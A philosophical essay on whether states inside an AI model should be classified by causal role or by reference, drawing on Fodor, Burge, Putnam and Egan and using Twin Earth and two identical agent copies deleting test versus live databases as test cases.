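# Causal role or reference: which internal states explain what an AI model does

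## States, contents and what there is to explain

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. The program passes through many internal states between input and output, and researchers look among these states for the reason it gave one answer and not another. They can sort the states by their causes and effects, meaning which inputs bring a state about and what it then brings about in the rest of the program. They can also sort them by what they are about, which is some thing or kind of thing outside the program, such as a bridge, a disease or a file on a server. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1970s over which way of sorting belongs in an explanation of what people do, and many of their arguments also apply to models.

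### What researchers find inside a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its weights are numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts a little at a time until the model predicts the next token of its training text well. After that, they normally stay fixed. Its activations are numbers that it computes afresh for each input, layer by layer, from the input and the weights. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network's counterpart to a standing belief would lie in its weights, and its counterpart to a judgement made at a particular moment would lie in its activations. A standing belief is one that a person holds even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France.

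A single activation often doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that many researchers now suspect that networks spread what they encode over many units, along directions that are almost perpendicular. If a layer has activations a₁, …, aₙ, a direction is a list of fixed numbers d₁, …, dₙ, and its value for a given input is the sum d₁a₁ + … + dₙaₙ. Researchers call a direction or a single unit a feature when they treat it as one variable, and they usually give it a verbal label.

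Probes are one tool for finding features. A researcher collects the activations a network produces for pictures of cats and for other pictures, then trains a small classifier to distinguish the two sets of activations. If the classifier is accurate, the activations carry information about whether the picture shows a cat. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes on its activations. The probes could detect, for instance, whether a black tile lay on square e4.

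Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require someone to choose a property beforehand. It is a second network that learns to reproduce the model's activations through a middle layer in which nearly all units must be zero at any one time. Researchers then look at which inputs switch each middle unit on. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million middle units on the activations of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it.

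Correlations of this kind don't show what a feature does. To find out, researchers intervene by setting an internal variable to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. When they replaced the Othello network's pattern for a black tile on e4 with its pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. When they amplified the bridge unit, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

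### Vehicles and contents

Researchers use the word "feature" for two things. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known interpretability papers, in which a feature is sometimes a part of the network that weights connect to other parts, and sometimes the colour red or the snout of a dog. Philosophers call the physical or numerical item that does the representing, here a unit or a direction, the vehicle. They call what it represents the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. Two vehicles can share a content, as the English "water" and the French "eau" do. It is harder to say whether two vehicles that match exactly can differ in content, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

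Imagine a unit in an image classifier that becomes active when the picture shows a cat. The unit's causal role is its whole pattern of causes and effects within the system. It consists of the pixel arrangements that activate the unit, the units it excites or suppresses in later layers, and its contribution to the final label. This role includes nothing outside the system. The unit also tracks cats, meaning that its activity reliably correlates with their presence. It may also refer to cats, meaning that it is about them.

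Tracking and reference differ in whether the unit can be wrong. Suppose a fox at dusk activates the unit. If the unit merely tracks cats, the fox only makes the correlation slightly weaker. If the unit refers to cats, it has misrepresented the fox as a cat. Reference therefore requires something that makes the unit stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things in general, which include the fox. Williams and colleagues describe the search for this as the search for a theory of content, and philosophers have not settled on one. Chalmers finds two ideas in most of the candidates. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about under the relevant conditions, which might be those of evolution or of training. The other is that a state represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. Probes provide evidence about what information a state carries, and interventions provide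 evidence about how the system uses it.

Some theories of content make reference depend on causal role. *Conceptual-role* theories do so explicitly, by locating a concept's meaning largely in its relations to other concepts. Someone could accept such a theory and still classify states by what they refer to, because what fixes a state's reference is a separate question from whether an explanation should sort states by reference.

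### The two claims

Individuating states means specifying when two of them count as the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* uses the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of sunburn. Two patches of red skin could match cell for cell, even if the sun burned one and a lamp burned the other. Only the first would be sunburn, because sunburn must be caused by the sun. The difference doesn't matter to a doctor choosing an ointment, but it does to a relative who wonders where the patient spent the afternoon. Although sunburn is defined by an outside cause, it is still on the skin. Similarly, a model's state can be classified by its outside causes and still be inside the model.

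According to the causal-role claim, two states count as the same kind, for the purpose of explaining what a system does, if and only if they have the same causal role. According to the rival reference claim, they do if and only if they refer to the same thing, kind or property. Someone who holds the causal-role claim can accept that states refer, and denies only that the explanation should classify them by what they refer to. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher most closely associated with the dispute, argued in the 1980s that only causal role serves explanation and later came to think that reference is enough.

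The causal-role claim and the reference claim classify states in opposite ways in two kinds of case. In a twin case, two systems are alike inside but their states refer to different things, so the states belong together under the causal-role claim but not under the reference claim. In a Frege case, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, two states of one system refer to the same thing but play different causal roles, so they belong together under the reference claim but not under the causal-role claim.

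### Twin Earth and arthritis

Hilary Putnam devised the best-known twin case in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* describes Twin Earth as a planet that duplicates Earth and its inhabitants, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, which has a different microstructure from H₂O. The year is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth, and his exact duplicate lives on Twin Earth. Both use the word "water" and would agree that water is wet.

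Putnam argued that speakers in 1750 recognised water by its look and taste but meant the word "water" to apply to whatever shared the underlying nature of the stuff around them. That stuff was H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his duplicate's to XYZ, though nothing inside the two men differs. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended the point from words to beliefs. On their view, Oscar believes that water is wet, but his duplicate does not, because he has never come across water.

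The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a small defect in the story. The human body is mostly water, so a man on a planet without water cannot be Oscar's exact duplicate. Putnam had other examples without this problem, such as a planet on which aluminium and molybdenum have changed places.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, presents a thought experiment that varies a person's society but not the natural world. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, most of them true, and also believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same physical history, sensations and inner speech, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply the word "arthritis" to a wider range of ailments, including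 the one in his thigh. On Burge's interpretation, the word there does not mean an inflammation of the joints alone, the patient knows no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. He therefore uses the same words to express a different belief, which may well be true.

Tim Crane objected to that last step. He argued that the patient has the same dispositions in both situations, and so has the same concept in both. That concept also covers the condition in his thigh, and the patient wrongly thinks it is what his doctor means by "arthritis". If Crane is right, the example does not give two beliefs with different contents. Externalists, the philosophers whom Putnam and Burge persuade, hold that at least some content is broad, meaning that it depends partly on a system's surroundings or history. Narrow content would be content that any exact internal duplicate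 of the system must share, and philosophers dispute whether there is any.

### Two twin cases for a language model

A language model makes a better twin than Oscar does, because its weights are numbers and contain no water. Let the inhabitants of Earth and Twin Earth write exactly the same texts up to 1750, letter for letter. Much later, engineers on each planet train a model on those texts and on nothing else. They use the same design, the same starting weights, the same order of training text and hardware that does arithmetic in exactly the same way. Training is then a fixed calculation,

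W = T(W₀, D, r),

where W₀ stands for the starting weights, D for the text and r for the order and any other random choices. The chemistry of the lakes appears nowhere on the right-hand side. It could affect the weights only by way of D, and D is byte-identical on the two planets. So both sets of engineers end up with the same W, and for any given prompt the two models compute the same activations. Yet one model learned the word "water" from people who were writing about H₂O, and the other from people who were writing about XYZ.

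Whether the models' states therefore refer to different liquids depends on whether they refer to anything. Most of the existing debate is about the words that models produce. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether these words have meaning or are like ant tracks in the sand that happen to resemble writing. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community in which his name has a history of use. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on that community's texts may inherit reference in much the same way. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history does not in general ground its reference. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that people who borrow a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *The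 Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) relies on this condition, which implies that models do not inherit reference in this way if they lack such intentions.

Even if a model does inherit reference, that may not explain much of its behaviour. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that externalist accounts have not yet explained what internal organisation would let inherited reference guide what a model does. The objection has some force in the two-planets case, since the internal organisation is the same on both planets. People who doubt that current models refer can still use the case to test what reference would add to an explanation if models had it.

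In the other twin case, a company runs two copies of one model as agents that can send commands to other software. Both are told, in the same prompt, that they are working on a test server and should clear the current database. Because their weights, prompt and random choices are the same, both compute the same activations and issue the same delete command. But one copy is connected to the test server, which holds dummy records, and the other to a live server, which holds customers' orders. The case ends when the command goes out, before any reply from the server can make the two copies differ.

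In the two-planets case the histories differ, because the training text traces back to a different liquid on each planet. The copies in the two-servers case come from a single training run, and only their present surroundings differ. An externalist who ties reference to history will therefore say that "water" means different things on the two planets, but that "database" and "delete" mean the same thing in both copies. The thought "the current database" still applies to a different database in each copy.

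Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, makes the same distinction with an example. Alfred believes of the apple in front of him that it is wholesome, and he is right. If someone had replaced it with a rotten apple that looked identical, he would have been wrong. Burge thinks that Alfred's state of mind and its content are the same either way, and that Alfred merely applies the content to a different object. Burge denies that "water" works like this. He thinks the contents themselves differ between Earth and Twin Earth, because "water", unlike "this" or "here", does not change what it applies to from one occasion to the next.

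One could object that a network connection also has a short history, since somebody plugged in the cable. An externalist who counted that history would find more in common between the two cases. But the history can be arbitrarily short. Both copies could be connected to test servers until a technician moves one cable, a second before the command is sent. It would be strange if moving the cable changed what "database" means in that copy.

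### Tokens, deeds and success

Explaining "what the model does" can mean explaining at least three things: the output tokens, the deed (what the output brings about in the world), or the deed's success or failure, measured against the task or goal.

In the two-servers case, the two copies produce the same tokens, and an explanation of those tokens can cite the prompt, weights and activations, which the copies share. Their actions differ, however, because one copy deletes dummy records and the other deletes customers' orders. The same difficulty arises with people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth make the same movements at the tap, but only the man on Earth obtains water. The two men did different things if obtaining water is part of what he did, and the same thing if all he did was turn a handle.

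Whether an action succeeds can depend on whether the beliefs behind it are true. Chalmers describes people as performing actions that might satisfy their desires, at least if their beliefs about the world are true. Both copies of the model represent the current database as a test database, but only one is right. That copy completes its task, while the other destroys the orders. The copies are internally identical, so nothing inside them explains the difference in outcome.

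The two-planets case reverses the two-servers case, in which success differs although the inherited reference is the same. Suppose somebody on each planet asks how to make ditch water safe to drink, and each model answers that they should boil it. The tokens are the same, and whether the actions are the same depends on whether one describes them by the liquid. If boiling works on XYZ as it does on H₂O, the advice succeeds on both planets even though the inherited reference differs. An externalist who wants to explain success therefore needs more than the reference that a state inherits from its history. The explanation must also mention the object to which the state applies at the time, and whether the state represents that object correctly.

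## Fodor's arguments for classifying states by what is inside the system

Between 1980 and 1991 Fodor argued three times, on different grounds each time, that psychologists should not classify mental states by what they refer to. In 1980 he argued from what a computation can respond to, and in 1987 from how sciences in general classify things. By 1991 he had accepted that sciences often classify things by their relations to their surroundings, so he tried to show that reference is the wrong kind of relation. The two-servers case is a good test of these arguments because the two copies of the model are exact duplicates, but only one destroys customers' orders.

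### What a computation can respond to

Fodor (1980), in *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology*, separates two doctrines that psychologists often hold together. According to the representational theory of mind, believing or wanting something means standing in a certain relation to an internal representation. The computational theory of mind adds that mental processes operate on these representations only by virtue of their form, a claim Fodor calls the formality condition. He admits that he cannot define "form" exactly, but he counts an operation as formal if one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Such an operation need not involve anything like grammar, since rotating an image is also formal.

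A neural network can meet Fodor's formality condition without containing anything like sentences. Each layer of a language model multiplies and adds numbers, and one can write out all of this arithmetic without mentioning what any of the numbers stands for. The condition is therefore true of a language model by construction, whereas for people it is a hypothesis about the brain.

The argument runs as follows.

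1. A computational process responds to a representation only by virtue of its form.
2. Two representations can have the same form although they refer to different things, or although one is true and the other false.
3. So a difference in reference or truth that leaves the form unchanged makes no difference to what the process does.
4. A computational psychology explains behaviour by the processes that produce it, and classifies states by the properties to which those processes respond.
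5. So a computational psychology counts states with the same form as the same kind, whatever they refer to.

In the full paper, reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, Fodor illustrates step 3 with a computer whose senses write symbols on a tape. If the same symbols end up on the tape, the later steps of the computation are the same whether the senses report accurately or a demon at a typewriter makes everything up. Fodor also cites a real program, described by Terry Winograd in 1971, that discussed a small world of blocks, reported what it saw there, and planned how to rearrange it. The blocks didn't exist, but Winograd had set up the computer's memory as it would have been if they did. As Fodor describes it, all the program's beliefs were false, and this changed nothing about how it reasoned or planned.

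Fodor proposed that psychologists classify mental states as they would if the outside world made no difference. He called this policy "methodological solipsism", a phrase he borrowed from Putnam. He did not hold solipsism itself, the view that nothing exists outside one's own mind. Even a critical paper, *Methodological solipsism reconsidered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (1985), describes the solipsism as methodological and not ontological.

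The two copies of the model are in much the same position as Winograd's program, except that one of them happens to be right. Suppose their operators had given them a conditional instruction. It could take either of two forms:

(a) If this is a test server, clear the database.

(b) If you represent this as a test server, clear the database.

The copy on the live server breaks rule (a) when it clears the database, and obeys rule (b). But it cannot try to follow (a) in any way that differs from following (b). It could sensibly query the server's name before acting, but the reply would be another input, and the copy would still be acting on a representation of where it was. Fodor makes the point with a third rule, which tells someone to act if something is the case, whether or not they believe that it is. He compares it to the advice to buy low and sell high, which is no help even though everyone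 knows what following it would look like.

Fodor had another reason for wanting psychologists to classify states by how people represent things. Suppose John wants to meet a certain woman, who is the girl next door. A psychologist can't predict from this that he will visit his neighbours, because he may believe that the woman he wants to meet lives in Latvia. To predict what he does, the psychologist has to know how he represents her. If two representations of the same woman lead to different behaviour, Fodor thinks they must differ in form, since he finds it hard to see how else they could differ in their effects.

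Fodor conceded that classifying thoughts by form has a drawback. If Sam and Misha both think "I'm ill", their thoughts match in form, but Sam's may be true and Misha's false. Saying that they share a belief is odd if only one of them is right, but denying it is also odd, because both behave in the same way and we would like a single explanation of why. Fodor recommended keeping both classifications and using the formal one to explain behaviour. "The current database" works like "I" in this respect, and both copies send the same command for the same reason.

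Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt. Even if a process cannot respond to reference, a person explaining what the process did may still want to mention it. A lock responds only to a key's shape, which is enough to explain why the door opened, but explaining the burglary also requires knowing that the key was stolen. Fodor answers that no theory has to explain an act under every true description of it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Darcy, whom she later marries. A theory of what caused her rudeness doesn't have to explain why she insulted her future husband. Similarly, a theory of the model could explain why the copy sent a delete command without explaining why it destroyed the orders.

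This answer is reasonable, but it narrows the conclusion. Fodor claims only that the part of psychology concerned with the mental causes of behaviour should respect the formality condition, and he lets psychologists choose which descriptions of behaviour their theory will explain. For the model, the behaviour to be explained would be described as output tokens. An externalist who wants to explain deeds or their success can accept the whole argument.

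Fodor thought that such an externalist would still fail in practice. A science of how thoughts relate to their objects would need laws, and those laws would need the right descriptions of the objects. "What Granny likes with her herring" picks out salt, but no law of nature uses that description. A law could use "NaCl", but psychologists had to wait for chemists to supply that term. Since people can think about anything, psychologists who wanted such laws would have to wait for the rest of science to finish. Fodor adapted this argument from the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, who concluded in 1933 that the study of meaning would remain weak until human knowledge had advanced a great deal.

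The argument's standard seems too strict. An engineer who knows which server a copy is connected to can reliably predict what a delete command will destroy without a physical theory of servers. Fodor could reply that such predictions are not laws. But he later accepted that science can use the property of being a planet, and we cannot tell whether a rock is a planet from a physical description of the rock alone. If astronomers can use a property like that, it is less clear why psychologists must wait for a physical theory before doing the same.

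### The coin and the cable

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor stopped relying on the nature of computation and appealed instead to how any science classifies things. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, sets out his argument and quotes its main steps. Fodor calls every particle in the universe an H-particle when a certain dime of his is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. By turning over the dime, he can change every particle in the universe from one kind to the other. He says a physicist would be mad to adopt this classification, because being an H-particle doesn't affect what a particle can do. He thinks psychologists would make the same mistake if they put Oscar's belief and his duplicate's belief into different kinds.

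The argument can be stated in five steps.

1. Sciences classify things by their causal powers.
2. Two things have the same causal powers if and only if they would have the same effects in every context that the laws of nature allow.
3. Causal powers depend only on a thing's internal make-up, so exact internal duplicates have the same causal powers.
4. The states of exact internal duplicates can differ in what they refer to.
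5. So a science of the mind should count the states of exact duplicates as the same kind, even if they refer to different things.

Philosophers call this position individualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the comparison in premise 2 with an astronaut on the Moon who can easily lift a hundred-kilogram weight, while someone on Earth cannot. This doesn't make the astronaut stronger, because comparing their strength means comparing what they can lift in the same place.

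The test is easy to apply to the model. Let A be the copy connected to the test server and B the copy connected to the live server, and let E(X, c) stand for the effects of copy X in context c. Then

E(A, test) = E(B, test) and E(A, live) = E(B, live),

because either copy would delete whatever database it was connected to. The effects that actually occur are E(A, test) and E(B, live), and these differ. But to conclude from this that the copies have different powers would be like comparing a lift on the Moon with a lift on Earth.

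Fodor supports premise 3 by arguing that the surroundings can change the powers of a mental state only by affecting the body. If the liquid in the lakes gave Oscar's belief new powers but left his body exactly as it was, its influence would have to bypass his senses and nerves, and Fodor dismisses such mechanisms as crazy. Likewise, moving a network cable changes none of the model's activations before the command goes out, so it cannot change what those activations do inside the model. *Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation* traces much of the appeal of individualism to general views of this kind about causation and explanation, which are not specifically about minds.

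The obvious objection is that the duplicates do behave differently, since Oscar asks for water and his duplicate asks for XYZ. Fodor replies that brain states cause behaviour too, so if the two requests count as different behaviour, the two men's brain states must also have different powers. He rejects that conclusion because nobody thinks that their brains differ.

Egan illustrates the flaw in the reply with two telephone answering machines that are identical inside and play exactly the same sounds. One belongs to a single person and greets callers with "I love you". The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and greets them with "Isle of View". A linguist would count these as different messages, but nobody would infer that the machines differ inside. That inference would work only if a difference in kind between effects required a difference in kind between their causes, which Fodor's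 opponents deny. So one can say that copy A cleared dummy records and copy B destroyed customers' orders, and count these as different actions, without having to find any difference in the copies' activations.

Egan does not think this vindicates the externalists, who make a similar leap when they infer different mental states from different behaviour. Even if the deeds differ in kind, externalists still have to show that different states explain the difference better than different surroundings do. In the two-servers case, the surroundings look like the better explanation. B's connection to the live server explains why the orders disappeared, and it is hard to see what treating B's state as a separate kind would add. Egan makes a similar complaint about H-particles. She does not object in principle to a classification that mentions a coin, but she finds this one useless because physicists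 can explain everything just as well without it.

This is a better diagnosis than Fodor's, because scientists often classify things by more than their internal make-up. Egan points out that geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by its origin. If animals evolved that were just like pterodactyls except in their ancestry, biologists would count them as a new species. Premise 3 also cannot hold for fundamental particles, because physicists presume that they have no internal structure on which their powers could depend.

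In reply to the worry about crazy mechanisms, Burge agrees that causation is local and that the environment affects a person's mind only through the person's body. But he denies that this determines how to classify the states involved. A geologist who calls a rock igneous classifies it by its molten past, without thinking that this past still acts on it from a distance. Egan explains the point by distinguishing particular events from kinds of event. One particular state of copy B caused one particular command through electrical changes in the hardware. Describing that state as being about the live database identifies what kind of state it was, without adding another cause. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, also rejects the idea that the causal powers of such states must depend only on local microstructure.

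The reply answers the point about crazy mechanisms, but not the one about comparison across contexts. Burge addresses that with another example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports. In it, an organ is so like a heart that a surgeon could replace either with the other, but its function is to pump waste. The two organs have the same causal powers by Fodor's test. Burge thinks it would still be reasonable to put them in different kinds, because we usually identify a thing's causal powers relative to its normal environment.

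How this applies to the two copies depends on what environment is normal for a language model. If training determines that, the copies have the same normal environment, since they come from a single training run, and they belong together under Burge's principle, as they do for Fodor. If deployment determines it, the copies may differ as the heart and the waste pump do, since the company may have installed one to tidy up test servers and the other to look after live orders. An externalist who ties reference to history has some reason to choose training. In that case, the example supports distinguishing the models on the two planets, but not the copies on the two servers.

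Gaukroger (2017), in *Why broad content can't influence behaviour*, defends Fodor's side. In the test she defends, we hold a person's internal properties fixed, vary only how their mental states relate to other things, and ask whether their behaviour would ever change. She rejects four replies to the claim that it would not. She concludes that knowing a mental state's relational properties is less useful for prediction than knowing its internal properties together with the context. Mahdavi and Zakeri, in *Examination of Fodor's Across-Context Test in Favour of Individualism*, also side with Fodor.

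The two-servers case suggests why classifying states by what they refer to might be worse for predicting behavior. Someone who knows only that a copy's state is about the live database cannot tell whether the copy will delete that database, back it up or leave it alone. The copy's activations and its connection are enough to predict both the command and what it will destroy.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to externalists, though. On most of their theories, a system's internal make-up, surroundings and history determine what its states refer to, so someone who already knew all three could hardly make better predictions by also being told the reference. People seldom know that much about one another or about a model. Reference might still be a useful summary for someone who knows only some of these facts, and Gaukroger's conclusion does not exclude this.

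### Planets and conceptual connections

Examples like igneous rock make it hard to maintain that sciences ignore a thing's surroundings and history, and Fodor dropped that claim in 1991. In "A Modal Argument for Narrow Content", which Baker (1994) examines in *Content and Context*, he said that classification by relational properties is found throughout the sciences. One lump of rock may be a planet because it revolves around a star, while a molecule-for-molecule identical lump may not be. Fodor nevertheless counted being a planet as a causal power.

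Fodor also conceded that comparison across contexts does not eliminate differences in reference. If Oscar travelled to Twin Earth and asked for "water", he would still be asking for H₂O, although his hosts would bring him XYZ. His duplicate would be asking for XYZ wherever he went. So their requests would differ even in the same place.

The same is true of the models on the two planets, if they inherit reference at all. An engineer could carry the model trained on Earth to Twin Earth, and its word "water" would still have come from people who were writing about H₂O. But if a technician swaps the cables of the copies on the two servers, "the current database" in each copy refers to the other database, so the difference in reference does not stay with the copies. Fodor's 1987 argument is therefore enough for the two servers, but he needed something more for the two planets.

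His new argument depends on the idea of a conceptual truth, a truth that follows from the concepts involved, such as that bachelors are unmarried.

1. Psychologists should classify mental states by properties that make a difference to their causal powers.
2. A difference between two causes is a difference in causal power, with respect to some difference between their effects, only if it is not a conceptual truth that causes which differ in the one way have effects which differ in the other.
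3. It is a conceptual truth that thoughts which differ in being about water or about XYZ have effects which differ in being directed at water or at XYZ.
4. So this difference in reference is not a difference in the causal power of thoughts to produce behaviour.
5. So if psychologists classify mental states by content, they must use a content that exact duplicates share.

One of Fodor's examples for premise 3 is drilling. Oscar drills for water, while his duplicate makes the same movements but drills for XYZ. Their actions differ because their thoughts differ, but nobody had to discover this, since drilling counts as drilling for water because the driller was thinking of water. Fodor contrasts this with someone who gets headaches from thinking about topology. If thinking about topology does cause headaches, that fact could have been otherwise, so the power to cause them can be a genuine causal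 power.

Stephen Stich, another philosopher of mind, found a gap in the condition. Suppose that water is George Bush's favourite drink. Then Oscar's thoughts about water lead to actions concerned with Bush's favourite drink, and his duplicate's thoughts don't. This connection is not a conceptual truth, since Bush might have preferred something else, so under the condition the difference in reference would count as a difference in causal power. Fodor did not want the matter to depend on Bush's tastes, and he added a requirement. Baker has to reconstruct it, because Fodor never wrote out the amended condition in full. Roughly, an effect does not count if the thought has it only by way of another effect with which the thought is conceptually connected. Oscar's actions concern Bush's favourite drink only because they are directed at water, so this effect does not count.

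When applied to the live server, the amended condition gives the result Fodor wanted. The copy has a state about the live database, and the command this state produces is to delete the live database. That connection is conceptual, but the state's connection with the loss of the customers' orders is not, because a backup could have saved the orders. However, the state leads to that loss only through the deletion of the live database, so the loss doesn't count under the amended condition either.

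Baker thinks she has an effect that does count. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. She imagines another community whose similar-sounding word covers only jadeite. Two contestants, one from each community, are exact duplicates, and neither knows that there are two kinds of stone. On identical quiz shows, each looks at a piece of nephrite and says "The stone is jade". The English speaker wins the grand prize and the other contestant wins nothing. They get different results because their beliefs are about different things. Yet no conceptual truth connects believing that a stone is jadeite or nephrite with winning, because the same belief wins no prizes outside a quiz.

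It isn't clear that the example escapes Fodor's amendment. The English speaker wins by asserting that the stone is jadeite or nephrite, and it is a conceptual truth that putting a belief with that content into words produces an assertion with that content. Winning then seems to relate to the belief as Bush's favourite drink relates to thoughts about water. Baker tests the amended condition with winning itself as the effect and does not consider the assertion as an intermediate step.

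But if Fodor's defenders give her this answer, they exclude far too much. Copy B's network connection also leads to the loss of the orders through something conceptually connected to it, a command that goes to the live server. By the same reasoning, the connection would have no causal power to bring about the loss. That is absurd, since the orders would have survived if a technician had moved the cable in time. Almost any cause has some effect that can be described in terms of the cause. To rescue the condition, Fodor's defenders would have to specify which intermediate descriptions are allowed without simply assuming that reference is excluded. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) similarly concludes that Fodor relies on inconsistent interpretations of his condition, and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he claims.

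The planet example also raises a problem for the earlier argument, which compared the causal powers of the two servers by swapping them. Suppose we swap the planet with the identical lump of rock. The lump now revolves around the star, so it is a planet and has all the effects the original planet had. If swapping is the right way to compare causal powers, then being a planet is not a causal power, contrary to what Fodor says.

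Baker looks for a less strict version of the test, under which two things differ in power if there is any context in which one has an effect that the other lacks. She imagines an international quiz whose translators work out what each contestant's word means, so that the English speaker's answer wins and her duplicate's loses. An engineer with access to the training records could tell the models from the two planets apart in the same way. Fodor might object that the records would be causing the difference. Baker replies that one can build a detector for almost any property, as Fodor allowed, and that it would be arbitrary to forbid detectors only in this case.

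Baker traces these difficulties to three claims that cannot all be true. Fodor holds that things with different causal powers must differ in internal make-up, that a planet has different causal powers from something that is not a planet, and that a planet and a lump that is not a planet can have the same internal make-up. Fodor had written to her that he was not guilty of an earlier version of the inconsistency, but he did not say which claim he would reject.

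Baker recommends that Fodor reject the claim that causal powers depend only on internal make-up. He could try to keep the claim for minds alone, on the grounds that any psychological law must work through mechanisms in the brain. Baker answers that a mechanism does not determine how it is used. The mechanism that pays out money in a cash machine could also print slips telling a manager which employees to dismiss. Likewise, the same hardware operations carry out the delete command on both servers, but the result is routine cleaning on one and a serious loss of data on the other.

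If that is right, no general fact about causation forces psychologists to classify states by what is inside the system, though it may still be a good idea. Egan, who rejects Fodor's 1987 argument, expects that psychology will most likely be individualistic anyway because of what psychologists are trying to explain. For interpretability researchers, the case for classifying states this way is strongest when they want to know why a model produced certain tokens, because a classification that separated the two copies would then give two explanations where one is enough.

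### Classifying by role without defining content by role

Fodor accepted that mental states refer. In 1980 he gave the example of the baseball pitcher Robin Roberts, who won 28 games in a season. When Fodor thought about this, he was thinking about Roberts, and he supposed that some causal relation between them made this so. A computer that prints the right answer to a question about Roberts does not refer to him merely by going through its formal steps; something else would have to connect it with him. Fodor doubted only that psychologists could make a science of such connections.

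Fodor also rejected the conceptual-role theorists' view that a state gets its content from its causal role. On this view, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a symbol means "and" if it leads a thinker from two separate beliefs to their combination, and from the combination back to each of them. *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (Rey, 2018) includes this rejection in its summary of Fodor's main proposals about the mind.

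According to Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, Fodor opposed holism, the view that the content of each state depends on its connections with many others, because he thought it led to relativism and threatened the idea of psychological laws. If every change of belief altered the content of many other beliefs, two people would hardly ever believe the same thing, and no law could cover everyone who holds a given belief. The same problem would arise in comparing an AI model with its later versions, since a little further training might change the content of most of its states. Fodor preferred informational atomism, the view that a concept gets its content from its connection with things in the world, regardless of the thinker's other concepts.

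Someone can classify states by their causal role without thinking that causal role gives them their content. A bank can sort coins by diameter, although a coin doesn't get its value from its diameter. Similarly, a researcher could count a unit in one image classifier and a unit in another as the same kind because they have the same causes and effects, and still hold that each is about cats because of its connection with cats.

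Jacob objects that informational atomism deprives content of the causal role one would expect it to have. In 1980 Fodor thought he could avoid this problem because he expected differences in content to generally come with differences in form, which would allow thoughts about different things to have different effects. Twin cases are the exception, and they led him to argue for narrow content in 1987 and 1991. By the mid-1990s he no longer thought psychology needed narrow content.

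The formality argument supports classifying states by form, which is slightly different from classifying them by causal role. Fodor thinks that representations cannot differ in causal role unless they differ in form, but representations that differ in form can still have the same causal role. For example, two programs might store the same date in different formats and do exactly the same things with it. The stored dates would be two kinds of state by form but only one by causal role. The distinction does not affect Oscar and his duplicate or the two copies of the model, since exact duplicates match in both respects. It matters when we compare two networks that started from different random weights, because their activations may differ numerically even if they solve a problem in the same way.

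## Explanations that mention the system's surroundings

Even if all of Fodor's arguments fail, reference might not explain anything. Externalists still have to find cases where classifying states by what they refer to gives a better explanation. Burge thought vision science already contained some.

### What Marr's theory classifies

David Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT, set out a theory of vision in his book *Vision* (1982). The eye receives a flat pattern of light, and Marr asked how the brain gets from this pattern to the distances and shapes of things. According to his theory, the visual system begins by computing

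∇²(G ∗ I),

where I is the brightness at each point of the image, G ∗ I is a slightly blurred version of the image, and ∇² compares each point with the points around it. The result changes sign where the brightness changes most steeply, and Marr called such a place a zero-crossing. Later stages find edges and eventually build what he called the 2.5D sketch, which represents how far away each visible surface is and which way it faces.

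Many different scenes could produce the same flat image, so a visual system has to rely on general facts about the world, which Marr called natural constraints. One of them is that most things are rigid. *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (Egan 1992) cites Shimon Ullman's proof that three views of four points on a rigid body, not all in one plane, are enough to work out the body's three-dimensional structure. A visual system that treats moving points as parts of a rigid body will usually be right, but only because most things around it are rigid.

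In *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), Burge used the theory as evidence against individualism. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Marr's theory explains how a visual system gets information about its surroundings, and describes the system's states by what they represent.
2. What such a state represents depends on what normally causes it where the system lives.
3. Something else could have been the normal cause of the same physical states in the eyes and brain.
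4. The states would then have represented something else, and Marr's theory would have put them in a different kind.
5. So Marr's theory classifies visual states partly by the system's surroundings.

Burge imagines a person in whom thin shadows normally cause a certain visual state. Occasionally a thin crack causes it, and the person mistakes the crack for a shadow. A physical duplicate lives in a place where light behaves differently, so only cracks cause the state. Burge thinks the duplicate correctly sees cracks as cracks, and that Marr's theory would describe the two people's states differently for that reason.

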